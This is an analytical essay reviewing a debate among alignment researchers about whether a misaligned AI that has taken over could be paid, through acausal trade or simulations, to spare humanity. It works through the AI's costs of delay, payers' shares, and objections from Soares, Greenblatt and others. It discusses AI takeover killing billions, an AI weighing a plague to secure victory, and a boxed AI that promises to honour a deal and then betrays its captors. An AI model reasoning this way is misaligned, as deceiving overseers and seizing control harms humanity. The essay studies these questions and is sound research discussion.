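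If an AI gives up a plan that would have raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, it loses a hundredth of a universe on average. That is a million times Matolcsi's limit for a year's delay. Greenblatt gave a similar warning in his comment on the post. His range of a billionth to a ten-millionth applied to what the AI did once it had nearly complete control, and he thought getting it to change its takeover plans would take much more.

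His later estimates of how many people would die reflect this. In the Redwood Research notes, he guesses that if industrial expansion does not wipe out humanity, the takeover itself kills about a quarter of all people on average. Adding the other causes, he arrives at a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of humanity to die. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that an AI might spare people out of slight kindness, but Matolcsi quotes him as giving the takeover about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions. All three think an AI could have reason to keep people alive once it was in control, but that huge numbers might die before then.

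### What the payer would have to give

How much of this a payer could cover depends on its measure, which Greenblatt cautiously put at 1 per cent for evolved life. Suppose payers with that measure own universes the same size as the AI's, and reward the AI only if it spares its humans. If they give a share s of their wealth, the AI receives 0.01 × s of a universe on average. The AI breaks even when this equals its price c, so s must be at least 100 times c. The last column of the table shows what payers must give for the AI to receive ten times its price.

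| Price to the AI, as a share of a universe | Example of a cost this size | Payers' share for the AI to break even | Payers' share for a tenfold return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Six months' delay at Ord's rate | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | Greenblatt's later upper limit for preserving the Earth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁸ | A year's delay with aliens nearby, on Matolcsi's estimate | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
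| 10⁻⁷ | The top of Greenblatt's earlier range | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | An added risk of defeat of 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | An added risk of defeat of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Four days' delay, for an AI that discounts by 1 per cent a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10⁻³ | Five weeks' delay, for the same AI | 1 in 10 | Everything |

The payers would probably become unwilling to give more long before they ran out of resources. Matolcsi thinks enough people now living would contribute to raise a fraction of one part in 10 million of humanity's resources quite easily. Even the full ten-millionth would cover prices only up to 10⁻⁹. That is enough for Greenblatt's later estimate, but only a tenth of the possible price of a year's delay with aliens nearby. The millionth that Greenblatt expected evolved life to spend would just cover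 that delay, at 10⁻⁸.

The highest price that payers can meet, as a fraction of a universe, equals their share of the measure. If the price is one hundredth of a universe, payers with 1 per cent of the measure would have to hand over everything they owned for the AI to break even. At any higher price, even that would not be enough.

The deal doesn't become more like a Pascal's mugging when the AI has to give up more. If the most it can be offered is one universe, an AI that had to give up a thousandth of its own would refuse any offer with less than a one in a thousand chance of being honoured. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to justify that refusal, without a special rule against muggers. An AI that is still fighting for control is in this position. If releasing a plague would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 92 per cent, those offering the deal could not give it enough reason to hold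 back if they had only 1 per cent of the measure, even if they offered everything they had.

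## Does a low price give the AI any reason to pay?

Once an AI has secured its position, it might be able to spare humanity by giving up a hundred-millionth of its universe or less. But if its utility is linear, it values that hundred-millionth as much as any other piece of the same size, and will keep it unless giving it up gets the AI more of what it wants somewhere else. Soares rested much of his 2022 case against sparing deals on this point. A paperclip maximiser with billions of galaxies will still turn one more star system into paperclips, because it ends up with more paperclips that way.

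### The offer must depend on what the AI does

Soares begins with a being called Omicron, who puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another and tells an agent to take either or both. Omicron filled the boxes without regard to what the agent would choose, so the agent takes both. This is a variation on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory in which a predictor puts the million in the first box only if it expects the agent to leave the second. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential or updateless agent takes only the first box.

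The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right with probability a, an agent that takes only the first box expects a × $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both expects (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal when a is 0.5005, so Soares says that any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough to favour taking only the first box. At exactly that accuracy, the agent has a 50.05 per cent chance of finding the million if it takes only the first box and a 49.95 per cent chance if it takes both. The difference is one thousandth, the ratio of the $1,000 it gives up to the $1,000,000 it might gain.

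The same rule applies to sparing deals. Let q₁ be the probability that the AI is paid if it spares humanity, and q₀ the probability that it is paid if it does not. If the AI bears the price c whether or not it is paid, it gains by sparing humanity only when (q₁ − q₀) × V is greater than c, where V is the value of the payment. The break-even probability of c/V assumes that q₀ is zero. With a price of a hundred-millionth of a universe and a payment of a millionth, q₁ must exceed q₀ by more than 0.01. A lower price reduces the difference required, but if the payer would do the same thing either way, the AI loses by paying any price above zero.

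In Soares's main example, people have an AI locked in a box and want half the universe in return for letting it out. They look at its code, can't really follow it, and guess that it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word. On average, that would give them a quarter of the universe, which is more than they expect from the next AI someone builds, so they release it. But they would also have released an AI that planned to betray them, since it would have looked the same to them. The AI therefore gains nothing by being honest, and it can make twice as many paperclips if it keeps the half it promised them.

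People deciding whether to release an AI would still have to tell honest AIs from treacherous ones if they asked for only a single star. Asking for less only reduces how good their judgement has to be. If they want half the universe, they must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one to give an AI a reason to be honest. If they want a hundred-millionth of it, they need to be only about one part in 100 million more likely to release the honest one, though an inspection won't necessarily achieve even that.

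Soares considers this reply. He puts a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so an AI would have to be extremely sure that its captors' decision did not depend on its plans. He thinks it could be, given about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which a superintelligence might get by scanning its captors' brains or noticing that they had looked in the wrong part of the code. The AI only needs to know whether its captors would have caught this particular plan, even though people may well be better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones in general.

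He adds that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to make such a bargain could probably build a friendly AI instead. That is a good objection to bargaining with an AI in a box, but it has less force against a sparing deal whose payers have already built a friendly AI and have its help. In the simulation version, they can watch what the AI does before rewarding it. In the trade version, the AI cannot scan their brains or see where they looked, so it has to estimate how likely they are to respond to its conduct. If it thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that a payer would reward it for sparing people and give it nothing otherwise, q₁ and q₀ differ by 1 in 50, which is twice the difference it needs when the payment is 100 times the price.

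In the trade version, the payers also need a reason to pay. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt pointed out that they may not have one. The AI gives up the most during and just after its takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict what a distant civilisation will do. If the AI would have acted the same way early on whether or not the payers paid, they lose nothing by keeping their resources. The AI may realise this too, in which case no trade takes place. Greenblatt thought a well-specified, binding commitment by humanity might solve the problem.

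Another commenter suggested that the AI could keep people alive until it could assess the trade properly, and kill them if the trade fell through. If it killed them, it wouldn't have to give up sunlight to the Earth forever. But it would already have accepted a delay to its early expansion, and that delay is most of what it would lose by sparing humanity.

### Asking a billionaire for $77

Yudkowsky's billionaire example comes from an essay on sunlight that MIRI posted in September 2024. He was answering people who think a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He calculated that if you take the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune as the Earth intercepts of the Sun's output, you get $77.18. Arnault's wealth does not mean he will send $77.18 to a stranger who asks for it.

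This works as an answer to people who think the Earth is safe because sparing it would use only a tiny share of the AI's resources. In a follow-up, Yudkowsky defended checking whether a particular step in an argument is valid, whatever one thinks of the conclusion. Here, it doesn't follow that an AI will spare the Earth just because it easily could. The analogy also shows why a rich agent might refuse on principle to give money to everyone who wants only a little. At $77.18 each, Arnault would run out of money after 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population.

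Readers of the essay mentioned that Arnault has donated towards rebuilding Notre-Dame and to French food kitchens, although one argued that he chooses causes for his own reasons and that a stranger has no special claim on him. A low price does help when the giver already cares a little about the result. If an AI valued human survival at even a billionth of its universe, it would spare people whenever doing so took a smaller share than that, even if no one offered it anything in return. Christiano's hope that an AI might be slightly kind depends on this. Matolcsi agrees that such kindness is possible, but treats it as a separate argument, because a sparing deal is meant to work on an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

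The stranger in Yudkowsky's analogy offers Arnault nothing in return. To make the request more like a sparing deal, suppose the stranger has a rich friend who will pay Arnault $7,718 if and only if he sends the $77.18. Arnault breaks even in expectation if he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this is true. He might still throw the letter away, since a possible profit of about $7,600 may not be worth a billionaire's time to investigate. An AI with linear utility would look into any offer whose expected gain was greater than the resources it used to assess it. On Ord's figures, a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 150 galaxies, so such an AI would have reason to consider an offer of several times that much.

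*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers whether people could pay for their sunlight. Yudkowsky likens this to another plan for getting $77 out of Arnault. He is right to be doubtful if the payment has to come from people under the AI's control, because they own little that it couldn't take or make for itself. But an AI cannot seize resources in another branch of reality. It can have paperclips there only if whoever controls that branch makes them, so a payer there has something to offer.

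### A trillionth of the universe instead of half

Greenblatt complained in the comments on Soares's 2022 essay that it mostly argued against the wrong claim. He thought the important question was whether a misaligned AI would use a tiny fraction of its resources, between a millionth and a trillionth, for what existing people want. As Greenblatt read it, Soares set out to answer this question, moved on to whether an AI would hand over half the universe, and returned to small shares only near the end, where he almost admitted that a small share was plausible. Greenblatt agreed with Soares that decision theory would not get people a large share.

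In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, he made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's sunlight essay. He wanted writers who refute a weak argument to say when a stronger one exists for the same conclusion. Habryka replied that refuting weak arguments was still useful, particularly when people were relying on them to decide what to do.

Greenblatt's complaint is fair, but it only partly answers Soares. The size of the share strongly affects whether anyone has enough resources to make the AI a good offer. But an AI has no more reason to give away a trillionth for nothing than to give away half. Even for a trillionth, someone has to make an offer that depends on what the AI does.

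Soares accepted that people could make such an offer. He agreed that it was worth something if 1/(X × Y) exceeded the fraction of a universe the AI gives up by sparing its humans, where humans survive in 1/X of reality and give 1/Y of what they own there. The formula assumes that the survivors give this share only if the AI spares its humans. If they give a millionth, X must be below 100 when the AI gives up a hundred-millionth of a universe, and below 1,000 when it gives up a billionth.

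Under the concession, a low price helps in a limited way, because payers can make an acceptable offer even if they are poorer, less generous or fairly rare. If there are no payers, or if they give nothing, 1/(X × Y) is zero and the AI keeps the Earth however low the price is. Soares could therefore accept that an offer could work without giving up his original point. He still doubted that surviving humans were common enough, which depends on X, and expected other parties to make better offers.

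### What the winners already own

Habryka thought the whole argument was less important than it sounded. He described trade between branches as a possible multiplier on humanity's success. If people build a safe superintelligence in some branches, they can use what they own there to get things done in others, but if they fail in every branch, they have nothing to trade. In his view, game theory would not make an AI give humanity a larger share of the multiverse, so the arguments gave people no new reason for optimism and did not change what they should do now.

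He is right about resources. Suppose again that humanity wins in one of ten equal branches and pays the AIs in the other nine branches ten times what they give up. This payment uses less than a millionth of the winners' wealth. Humanity started with a tenth of all the resources in the ten branches, and after the trade it has nine more planets and very slightly less of everything else.

The trade increases the number of branches in which people survive from one to all ten, while slightly reducing resources. One commenter on Matolcsi's post assumed that a civilisation with 10 per cent of the accessible universe could save at most 10 per cent of the other Earths. After Matolcsi explained that he would give ten distant planets for one Earth, the commenter agreed that such a civilisation could save many more.

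Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the winners would want. Habryka cares mainly about humanity's control over the long-term future, which trade leaves almost unchanged. He also wasn't sure that winners should use their bargaining power to rescue people elsewhere, because he thought recreating an Earth in their own universe would probably be much easier. Matolcsi wants his friends and their children not to be killed, and doesn't regard a copy elsewhere as a full substitute. He is willing to trade resources to save them even if the trade adds nothing to the total resources under human control.

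Another commenter objected that the winners need not be human. Even if every civilisation like ours failed to control its AI, more competent aliens might succeed and give up resources to rescue the others. Habryka said he currently disagreed, but had not thought about it very hard. If the commenter is right, humans could survive in some branches even if humanity lost in all of them, though the resources would still have to come from a civilisation that had won.

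None of this conflicts with Soares's argument about the AI's motives. The AI gives up the Earth because winners elsewhere give it something it values more. The low price explains how winners who own a tenth of everything, or perhaps much less, could have enough to make this trade in many branches at once.

### Many small requests

An AI that would spare the Earth because doing so takes few resources might have trouble refusing other small requests. In 2022, Soares asked why anyone with influence over the AI would use it to help humans when they could ask for giant gold obelisks or anything else. If a billion parties each ask for a billionth of a universe and offer nothing in return, an AI that agrees to them all has nothing left. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made this objection to saving humanity out of charity, since every other species, including those that have not evolved yet, could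 make the same appeal.

The total is less of a problem when the parties making the requests give something in return. Suppose a billion parties in other branches each ask for a billionth of the AI's universe, and each gives it two billionths of a universe on average in return. If the AI agrees to everything, it ends up with nothing at home and the equivalent of two universes elsewhere. This doubles its holdings if it has linear utility and doesn't mind where its paperclips are. As long as the AI can grant every request and gains more from each than it gives up, the number of requests is no reason to refuse humanity's.

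The number of requests does matter if they share a fixed total probability. In the simulation version, the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation but not know who is running it. The simulators might want it to spare humans, or to build obelisks. If it gives itself a 50 per cent chance of being in a simulation and can think of ten equally likely kinds of simulator, each kind has a 5 per cent chance of being the real one.

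Suppose there are ten kinds of simulator, and each asks for one planet and offers ten. If the AI does what they all want, it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining ten planets and a 50 per cent chance of losing ten, so it breaks even on average. With 20 kinds, it would gain an average of five planets and lose an average of ten. Each individual offer would also be a bad one, because the chance that its maker was real would be only 2.5 per cent. If each kind offered 100 planets for one, the AI would gain on average with fewer than 100 kinds and break even at 100. Simulators that ask for less can offer more in return for each planet, so the deal can remain worthwhile with more possible kinds of simulator.

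Matolcsi wrote that his proposal could fail if the AI thought of enough reasons for someone to simulate it, because it might then stop trying to guess what the simulators wanted and do as it pleased. He found this unlikely because he expected few other possible simulators to seem as probable as a civilisation descended from humans and interested in its own past. Soares expected most rival offers to come from parties who were not running simulations.

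One of his examples was an AI in another branch where humanity has lost. It might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned one of its own into staples. The paperclip maximiser could accept this offer and still spare the Earth, because any planet will do for staples, unless there were so many good offers that it ran out of matter. Sparing the Earth would then have to bring in at least as much as the best offer it displaced. If every spare planet could be traded for two elsewhere, sparing the Earth would in effect mean giving up two planets. In the trade version, if the AI were offered ten planets for sparing the Earth, the break-even probability would rise from 1/10 to 1/5.

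It is hard to see why there would be so many offers of this kind. If the two branches have equal measure, a staple maximiser with linear utility would lose a planet overall by giving up two of its own to gain one elsewhere. Matolcsi made this point about AIs that might try to outbid humans for another AI's cooperation. Some people would give up much more than a planet to save the Earth, but an AI that treats all planets as raw material would not. Two such AIs might still trade in other ways, and he suggested they could make objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews, but that would not affect the deal over the Earth.

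### Rival bids for the Earth

A low price doesn't protect humanity if the AI gets a more profitable offer that is incompatible with sparing people. Suppose the payers' offer is worth 100 billionths of a universe to the AI on average, and the price of sparing humanity is 10 billionths. The AI then expects a profit of 90 billionths. If someone else offers it 200 billionths, on average, to clear the planet without delay, the AI earns more by killing everyone.

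The payers could raise their offer to just over 2.1 ten-millionths. If they hold 1 per cent of all measure, they would need to spend about 21 millionths of their wealth instead of 10 millionths. The low price leaves them plenty to bid with, but how much they would have to bid depends on who else wants the Earth and how much they want it.

Some commenters suspected that humanity might have powerful competitors from Earth's past. One warned that anyone who accepted Matolcsi's reasoning should also avoid offending the "Corvid-god", a superintelligence built by the descendants of crows in some other branch of history. If an AI should spare humans to please a successful human civilisation, humans should presumably treat crows well to please a successful crow civilisation. The same would apply to whales, elephants and Neanderthals.

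The commenter later put numbers on the comparison. Suppose the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20 per cent chance of eventually building a friendly AI, while humans evolve in 5 per cent of worlds and build one in only 0.01 per cent. The crocodiles' descendants would then control 2,000 times as much of reality as humanity's. An AI looking for trading partners might do better to find out what the crocodiles' descendants wanted and ignore the humans.

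Matolcsi accepted that this gave people a little extra reason to be kind to animals, but he didn't think the cases were alike. He doubted that future humans would simulate worlds where crows had built an industrial civilisation and reward those crows for being kind to baboons. People today don't care much more about baboons than about hippos, though baboons are much closer relatives. No crow 50 million years ago hoped that someone would make a deal with the primates to spare its descendants, but some of the people who control a future human civilisation may have lived through the development of AI and remember fearing that it would kill their families.

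He gave much the same answer to a commenter who asked why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't run its own simulations and reward AIs for making paperclips. He said it could, but it has nothing on the Earth that it wants to protect. Matolcsi thought few parties in the multiverse would value anything in our universe as people value the Earth, so humanity would be hard to outbid for it. This is a good reply about rivals who want matter, since they can get it from any planet. Even with 2,000 times humanity's resources, the crocodiles' descendants would endanger people only if they wanted something that required the Earth.

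This reply is weaker against anyone who wants humans for reasons of their own. Soares thought the most likely buyers were aliens in our own universe who would meet the AI as it expanded and pay for stored copies of human minds. He thought some might want to give those people a pleasant life, but others would have purposes that people would find strange. Greenblatt was sceptical, but allowed that some aliens might spend a huge share of their resources performing rituals on the original civilisation.

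The AI could sell copies of stored human minds to every alien who wanted them and still take a separate payment for leaving the original people alive, because, as Greenblatt pointed out, it can copy a stored mind for free. The two deals conflict if a buyer insists that no other version of those people exists, living or stored.

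## Is the probability of being paid tiny after all?

Only someone who controls a great deal of matter can compensate an AI for sparing its humans. If civilisations that kept control of their AIs hold even 1 per cent of all measure, they can do this with a tiny fraction of their resources, but if they hold only a trillionth, all their resources together can't make up for a year's delay. Soares suspects that humans who keep control of their AIs may be rarer than that, and his reason could hold even if people have a fair chance of success.

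### From a forecast to a share of branches

Soares distinguished a forecaster's uncertainty from the measure of branches when a reader of his 2022 essay asked whether branches where humanity succeeds could trade for the survival of people in branches where it fails. In his reply, which Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares guessed that the present state of the world already determines the outcome in almost every branch, and that people don't know what that outcome is.

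Suppose that building a safe superintelligence is either easy or hard. If it is easy, humanity fails in one branch in a trillion, and if it is hard, humanity succeeds in one branch in 10 billion. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is easy will give humanity about a 20 per cent chance overall. But an AI that has just taken over has strong evidence that the problem was hard, because takeovers are much rarer if it is easy. The AI should now put the chance that the problem was easy at about 1 in 4 trillion, so it should expect humanity to have succeeded in only about one branch in 10 billion.

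An updateless AI would still act on the earlier 20 per cent chance that humans won in nearly every branch. It might keep its side of a bargain with those humans even after learning that the problem was hard.

Soares's limit of 75 quantum coin tosses follows from how little such rare winners can offer. If humanity needed n tosses to land the right way, the winners have about 1/2ⁿ of the losers' measure. If they give away everything they own, they can provide an average of 1/2ⁿ of a universe for each universe an AI controls. An AI with linear utility will sell a star for this only if the star is a smaller share of its universe. If a universe contains about 4 × 10²² stars, the two shares are equal at 75 tosses, because 2⁷⁵ is about 4 × 10²². The number of stars is uncertain, so the limit is too. Ord's figures imply 15 billion reachable galaxies, which at 100 billion stars each would give a limit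 of about 70 tosses. Soares's own figure of 10⁻²⁴ of the universe for a star system would give about 80.

Few AIs would give up as little as a star, though. If sparing humanity takes a hundred-millionth of the AI's universe, winners who gave everything could compensate the AI only if humanity had needed no more than 26 lucky tosses. If they gave a millionth of what they owned, the limit would be six. The deal can therefore fail even when the odds are far better than 2⁻⁷⁵.

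Soares later said that he had not meant 75 tosses as an estimate of humanity's position. His best guess was that saving a doomed Earth, starting from today, would take more than 75, but he said he hadn't thought about this in detail and was open to argument.

### Counting from further back

Matolcsi saw no reason to count branches from today rather than from 200 years ago. The winners only have to resemble us closely enough for a proposal made here to be evidence that someone in their branch made a similar one and carried it out. Soares agreed that going further back helps. Quantum chance affects which people are born, so over 50 years it can change much of the population. He thought 75 tosses would very likely be enough to save the world if branches were counted from 50 years ago.

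But he thought this created a different problem. People whose branches split from ours shortly before a takeover would care about us in particular, but almost all of them would die too. Branches that split off generations earlier would include more survivors, but those survivors would have many more lost populations to think about. Matolcsi replied that the survivors would also be spread over many branches, so what matters is the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones. That is right about resources, though the survivors might still prefer to spend theirs on closer relatives.

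Soares also considered a case in which the survivors try to help everyone. One branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, a much better-run Earth from Yudkowsky's fiction, and nearly all the other branches die. Each surviving civilisation tosses 30 quantum coins to choose one of a billion dead ones, then spends a millionth of its resources on it. Soares put the average payment at a quintillionth of a universe, but a billionth times a millionth is a quadrillionth. Even a quadrillionth is ten million times too small to cover a hundred-millionth of a universe, although it would amount to more than a million stars.

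### Why work on a settled outcome?

Matolcsi and Greenblatt found it hard to see why Soares worked on AI safety if he thought the outcome was so nearly fixed. Matolcsi pointed out that quantum chance had decided whether Soares or some sibling was born. If all the quantum chance of the past 50 years could change humanity's odds by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's whole career couldn't change them by more either, and he would do more good by buying bednets to protect people from malaria.

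Greenblatt turned this into a calculation by assuming that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. Greenblatt would be surprised if the true figure were much lower, and thought that Soares might have reason to do something else if it were. A little quantum luck 35 years ago could have produced another person equally good at the work, so one lucky toss can reduce the risk by at least one in 10 billion, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. For branches that split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined using about ten tosses to spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so this would reduce the risk by one in 10 trillion.

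Soares asked whether someone in a deterministic universe should give up on it just because its fate was already determined, even if they didn't know that fate. He agreed that his choices matter because of the worlds where they can affect survival, and that he finds some such worlds plausible. For example, he could think there is a one in ten chance that the outcome is still open, and that otherwise the winners' measure is below 2⁻⁷⁵.

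This is a good answer, and it relies on a difficulty Greenblatt had already noticed. His calculation averages over how hard the problem might be, while a trade depends on which branches exist given how hard it actually is. The argument does show that someone who values safety work cannot be certain that the winners' measure is tiny in every case. But even if it fully succeeded, it would not show that the winners could offer enough for the deal to work. Greenblatt acknowledged that trade would be difficult if only about one branch in 10 billion survived. Matolcsi said the same of one in a billion, if keeping people physically alive delayed the AI by a year.

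### Insurance between civilisations

Soares was willing to assume that evolved life of some kind, mostly not human, gains control of the universe around it about 1 per cent of the time. He doubted that such life would use a millionth of its resources to rescue strangers when it could help creatures more like itself. Greenblatt suggested that it might rescue strangers as insurance, because no young civilisation knows whether it will need rescuing.

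In his simplest example, three planets have equal measure, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI. Their inhabitants would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any winning planet will give resources to the AIs on losing planets in exchange for sparing the inhabitants, but only if those inhabitants would have done the same. The agreement cuts each population's chance of dying from one in two to one in eight, the chance that all three planets lose.

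The AI's side of this deal is an ordinary gamble. If an AI has taken over one of the planets, there is a 75 per cent chance that humans won on at least one of the others. Suppose the humans on each planet where they won give up a thousandth of their universe, and the AIs that took over the remaining planets share the total equally. The AI's expected return is then 0.00075 of a universe. If sparing humanity takes a hundred-millionth of a universe, that return is 75,000 times what the AI gives up.

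Soares objected that the more competent planets could think a little longer and find out that they were safe. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who asks healthy people to join him in insuring against cancer. The smoker might argue that everyone would have wanted the insurance before knowing who was ill, but the healthy people could reply that they don't smoke. They might still give him money out of charity.

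Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he started smoking. He thought updateless reasoning was meant to solve this kind of problem. Soares was not convinced that it applied here. He could imagine ignoring a late digit of pi when deciding whether to make a deal, but a civilisation's competence affects how well it reasons about anything. He thought the proposed insurance resembled a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the small print, and that a competent civilisation would be suspicious of it.

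Another commenter thought Soares was wrong about who would honour the bargain. It would be the friendly AI that a successful civilisation had built, which could reason well while ignoring how likely its makers had been to succeed. On this view, the relevant figure is humanity's chance of success before anyone knew how hard the problem was, perhaps 15 per cent, rather than the measure of winners in a world where it turned out to be hard. This would largely answer Soares if the friendly AI had other reasons to honour such a bargain. But it assumes that the AI is updateless, which the defenders need to show is likely.

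The two also disagreed about how likely the members are to win or lose together. If the three planets always do, the agreement never saves anyone, because whenever one loses, no winner is left to pay. Soares thought real civilisations might come close to this, since the problem could be too hard for any that look as badly prepared as ours. Greenblatt asked him to consider only civilisations that seem about as competent as humanity. Even in the worst 10 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expected more than 0.1 per cent of them to keep control. At 0.1 per cent, they could cover a price of a hundred-millionth of a universe by giving up one part in 100,000 of their wealth.

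Their views were closer by the end. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people. He guessed that insurance had a 35 per cent chance of mattering on his own view of the risk and 20 per cent on Soares's, provided kindness had not already achieved most of what insurance could.

### Paying the wrong AIs

Another reason Soares thought payment improbable was that winners would struggle to direct it to the right AIs. He compared their task to working out the history of a gas that was once squeezed into one corner of its box. Plausible arrangements of the particles now are easy to describe, but almost none of them would return to the corner if run backwards in time. Likewise, distant winners could imagine a huge number of doomed civilisations that look plausible but have almost no measure.

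Each bit of entropy in the winners' extra uncertainty halves the average payment that reaches a real AI. Soares guessed that more than 50 bits might remain even after much investigation, and thought 1,000 was quite possible. If only one in a billion of humanity's cousin branches survived, that alone would be equivalent to about 30 halvings. Another 50 bits would bring the total to 80, and the survivors could no longer offer a star.

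Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same difficulty in reverse, because it doesn't know whether it is one of the AIs that really arose or one that the payers only imagined. He described a universe with two AIs, one real and one in a simulation run by aliens. They live in quite different worlds, and one wants paperclips while the other wants corkscrews. Both know that the simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up a simulated one, while the real AI will get nothing for giving one up. If neither can tell which it is, each gains on average by giving up a planet, since it is as likely to gain ten as to lose one. The aliens can therefore influence the real AI without knowing anything about it.

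He used a similar argument against the worry that there are too many possible AIs to pay. One commenter supposed it might take 100 bits to specify what an AI wants, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Matolcsi proposed that the winners in each branch spin a quantum wheel and pay whichever kind of AI it selects. Each kind would then receive one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the payments, but it would also make up one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the AIs that had taken over. The two fractions cancel out, as long as the wheel selects each kind about as often as that kind arises.

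Matolcsi proposed that judges decide the dispute for a stake of $100. While they were settling the terms in private, he persuaded Soares, who posted a correction. Soares now accepted that the winners' uncertainty need not meaningfully exceed the physical uncertainty. The winners might be able to watch planets in their own territory until evolved creatures there were about to release a dangerous AI, and use those cases as their sample. He also accepted that even if the winners' guesses remained very uncertain, AIs that could not tell real cases from simulated ones should take the offer, because AIs as a whole would control more. Soares said his claim that payers had to concentrate on real AIs had been "straightforwardly incorrect".

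He also conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of a contract, rather than on a whim, was not vanishingly small. He had earlier implied that hardly any would.

But Soares still thought the arrangement amounted to "sale to local aliens". Suppose aliens hide from an AI, wait for it to give its makers a star, and then reward it with two stars. They could get the same result by showing themselves, buying the makers from the AI for one star and giving them another to live on. Soares thought describing it as a sale made his worry about buyers with strange purposes easier to see. He also observed that people who say they would rescue alien victims of AI rarely add that the victims must have been willing to do the same for us, which makes the rescue sound more like kindness than a binding trade.

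When another commenter challenged the correction, Soares agreed that it would be hard in practice to convince a superintelligence that a simulated world might be real, and that simulators who failed to do so could get much less from it. He thought this made little difference, since aliens could still make deals with nearby AIs. Matolcsi still wanted to run simulations, because they might protect people in worlds where an AI eventually found no friendly aliens within reach.

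The correction removes a factor that could have made payment at least 2⁵⁰ times less likely. It doesn't show that winners are common. The probability of payment still depends on how often civilisations keep control of their AIs and how many of those that do would pay.

### Promises that fall due after victory

The people who promise to pay are afraid of dying, but those who have to keep the promise will already be safe. Matolcsi imagined that a million years after humanity's success, he would no longer fear for his friends and might consider giving up ten planets a poor use of resources. He wanted to commit in 2024 so that his present self would have some influence over the decision.

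Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, advised against this in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He thought people should commit only to considering the argument carefully after the transition to superintelligence, and to carrying out the scheme if it still seemed good. He warned that acausal trade might be dangerous and that a firm promise could be a mistake.

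Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone could make a firm promise, because he could think of nothing people might do today that would bind them after they had won. That weakened Matolcsi's case, since no one now knows whether the winners will choose to pay. Turchin replied that a young AI won't know either, so it will put the chance at 50 per cent and still accept the deal. Complete ignorance is a weak reason to choose 50 per cent, but the deal could still work if the chance were roughly that high. If half of the potential payers break their promises, the rest have to offer twice as much to give the AI the same expected payment.

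Dai compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, which he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replied that a child who promised a hundred-millionth of his future fortune, which would be $10 for a billionaire, would probably keep his word. But Dai thought the comparison was misleading because money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Future utilitarians might value each additional planet as much as the last, so a hundred-millionth of their resources would matter much more to them than $10 matters to a billionaire.

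A low price would then give the payer no more reason to pay than it would give a paperclip maximiser. Soares had also guessed that one large universe of happy people would be more than twice as good as two universes half its size, which would give the winners a reason to keep their resources together. Matolcsi's best reply is that the winners don't all have to agree, because the deal needs only a few people who still care about the lost Earths and control their own share of the universe.

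Greenblatt thought advance promises mattered only in fairly unusual cases. People who cared about other universes as much as their own could decide later to pay, and updateless people would do whatever they should have promised to do. A promise would mainly help evidential reasoners who cared less about other universes. Soares also thought some competent civilisations would pay, without needing a promise, to save branches where their own history had gone wrong.

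But not everyone who understands updateless reasoning accepts it. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, said he cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act as though he cared about worlds that do not exist. Dai no longer fully endorsed the theory, though he still preferred it to any other specific proposal. If the winners reason as DiGiovanni does, they may refuse to give anything up for worlds they don't think exist.

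Matolcsi promised less than he had first intended. He said that if humanity won and he was alive to see it, he would remember how frightening the period before had been. He would then argue for the scheme, and spend a significant part of his resources on it if necessary, unless someone found a serious new objection. Such a promise gives an AI some evidence about what the winners might do, but it leaves them room to change their minds.

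### What a young AI can predict

As Greenblatt warned, the AI has to make its largest sacrifice before it can predict its payers well. Once mature, it might be able to model a distant civilisation in detail, but at first it would have to rely on general evidence, such as what people wrote before the takeover and how often creatures like them keep their promises.

Matolcsi considered this an ordinary prediction problem. During training, an AI learns to predict which answers people will reward, and it could use similar skills to guess what a successful human civilisation would want. The AI may therefore be able to tell that such a civilisation would want people left alive. It is harder to predict whether the civilisation would still keep its side of the deal after everyone's fate was settled, because the AI's training may have included nothing like that situation.

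The AI should count mainly on payers who are updateless or have somehow bound themselves, because other payers would have no reason to reward a choice that their decision could not have influenced. The binding commitment Greenblatt suggested would not be enough if only one branch made it, because people in a losing branch would also need humans in other branches, or aliens, to have made similar commitments. If Dai is right that no promise made now can bind the winners, the probability of being paid depends almost entirely on how many of them turn out to be updateless.

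### How long the odds are

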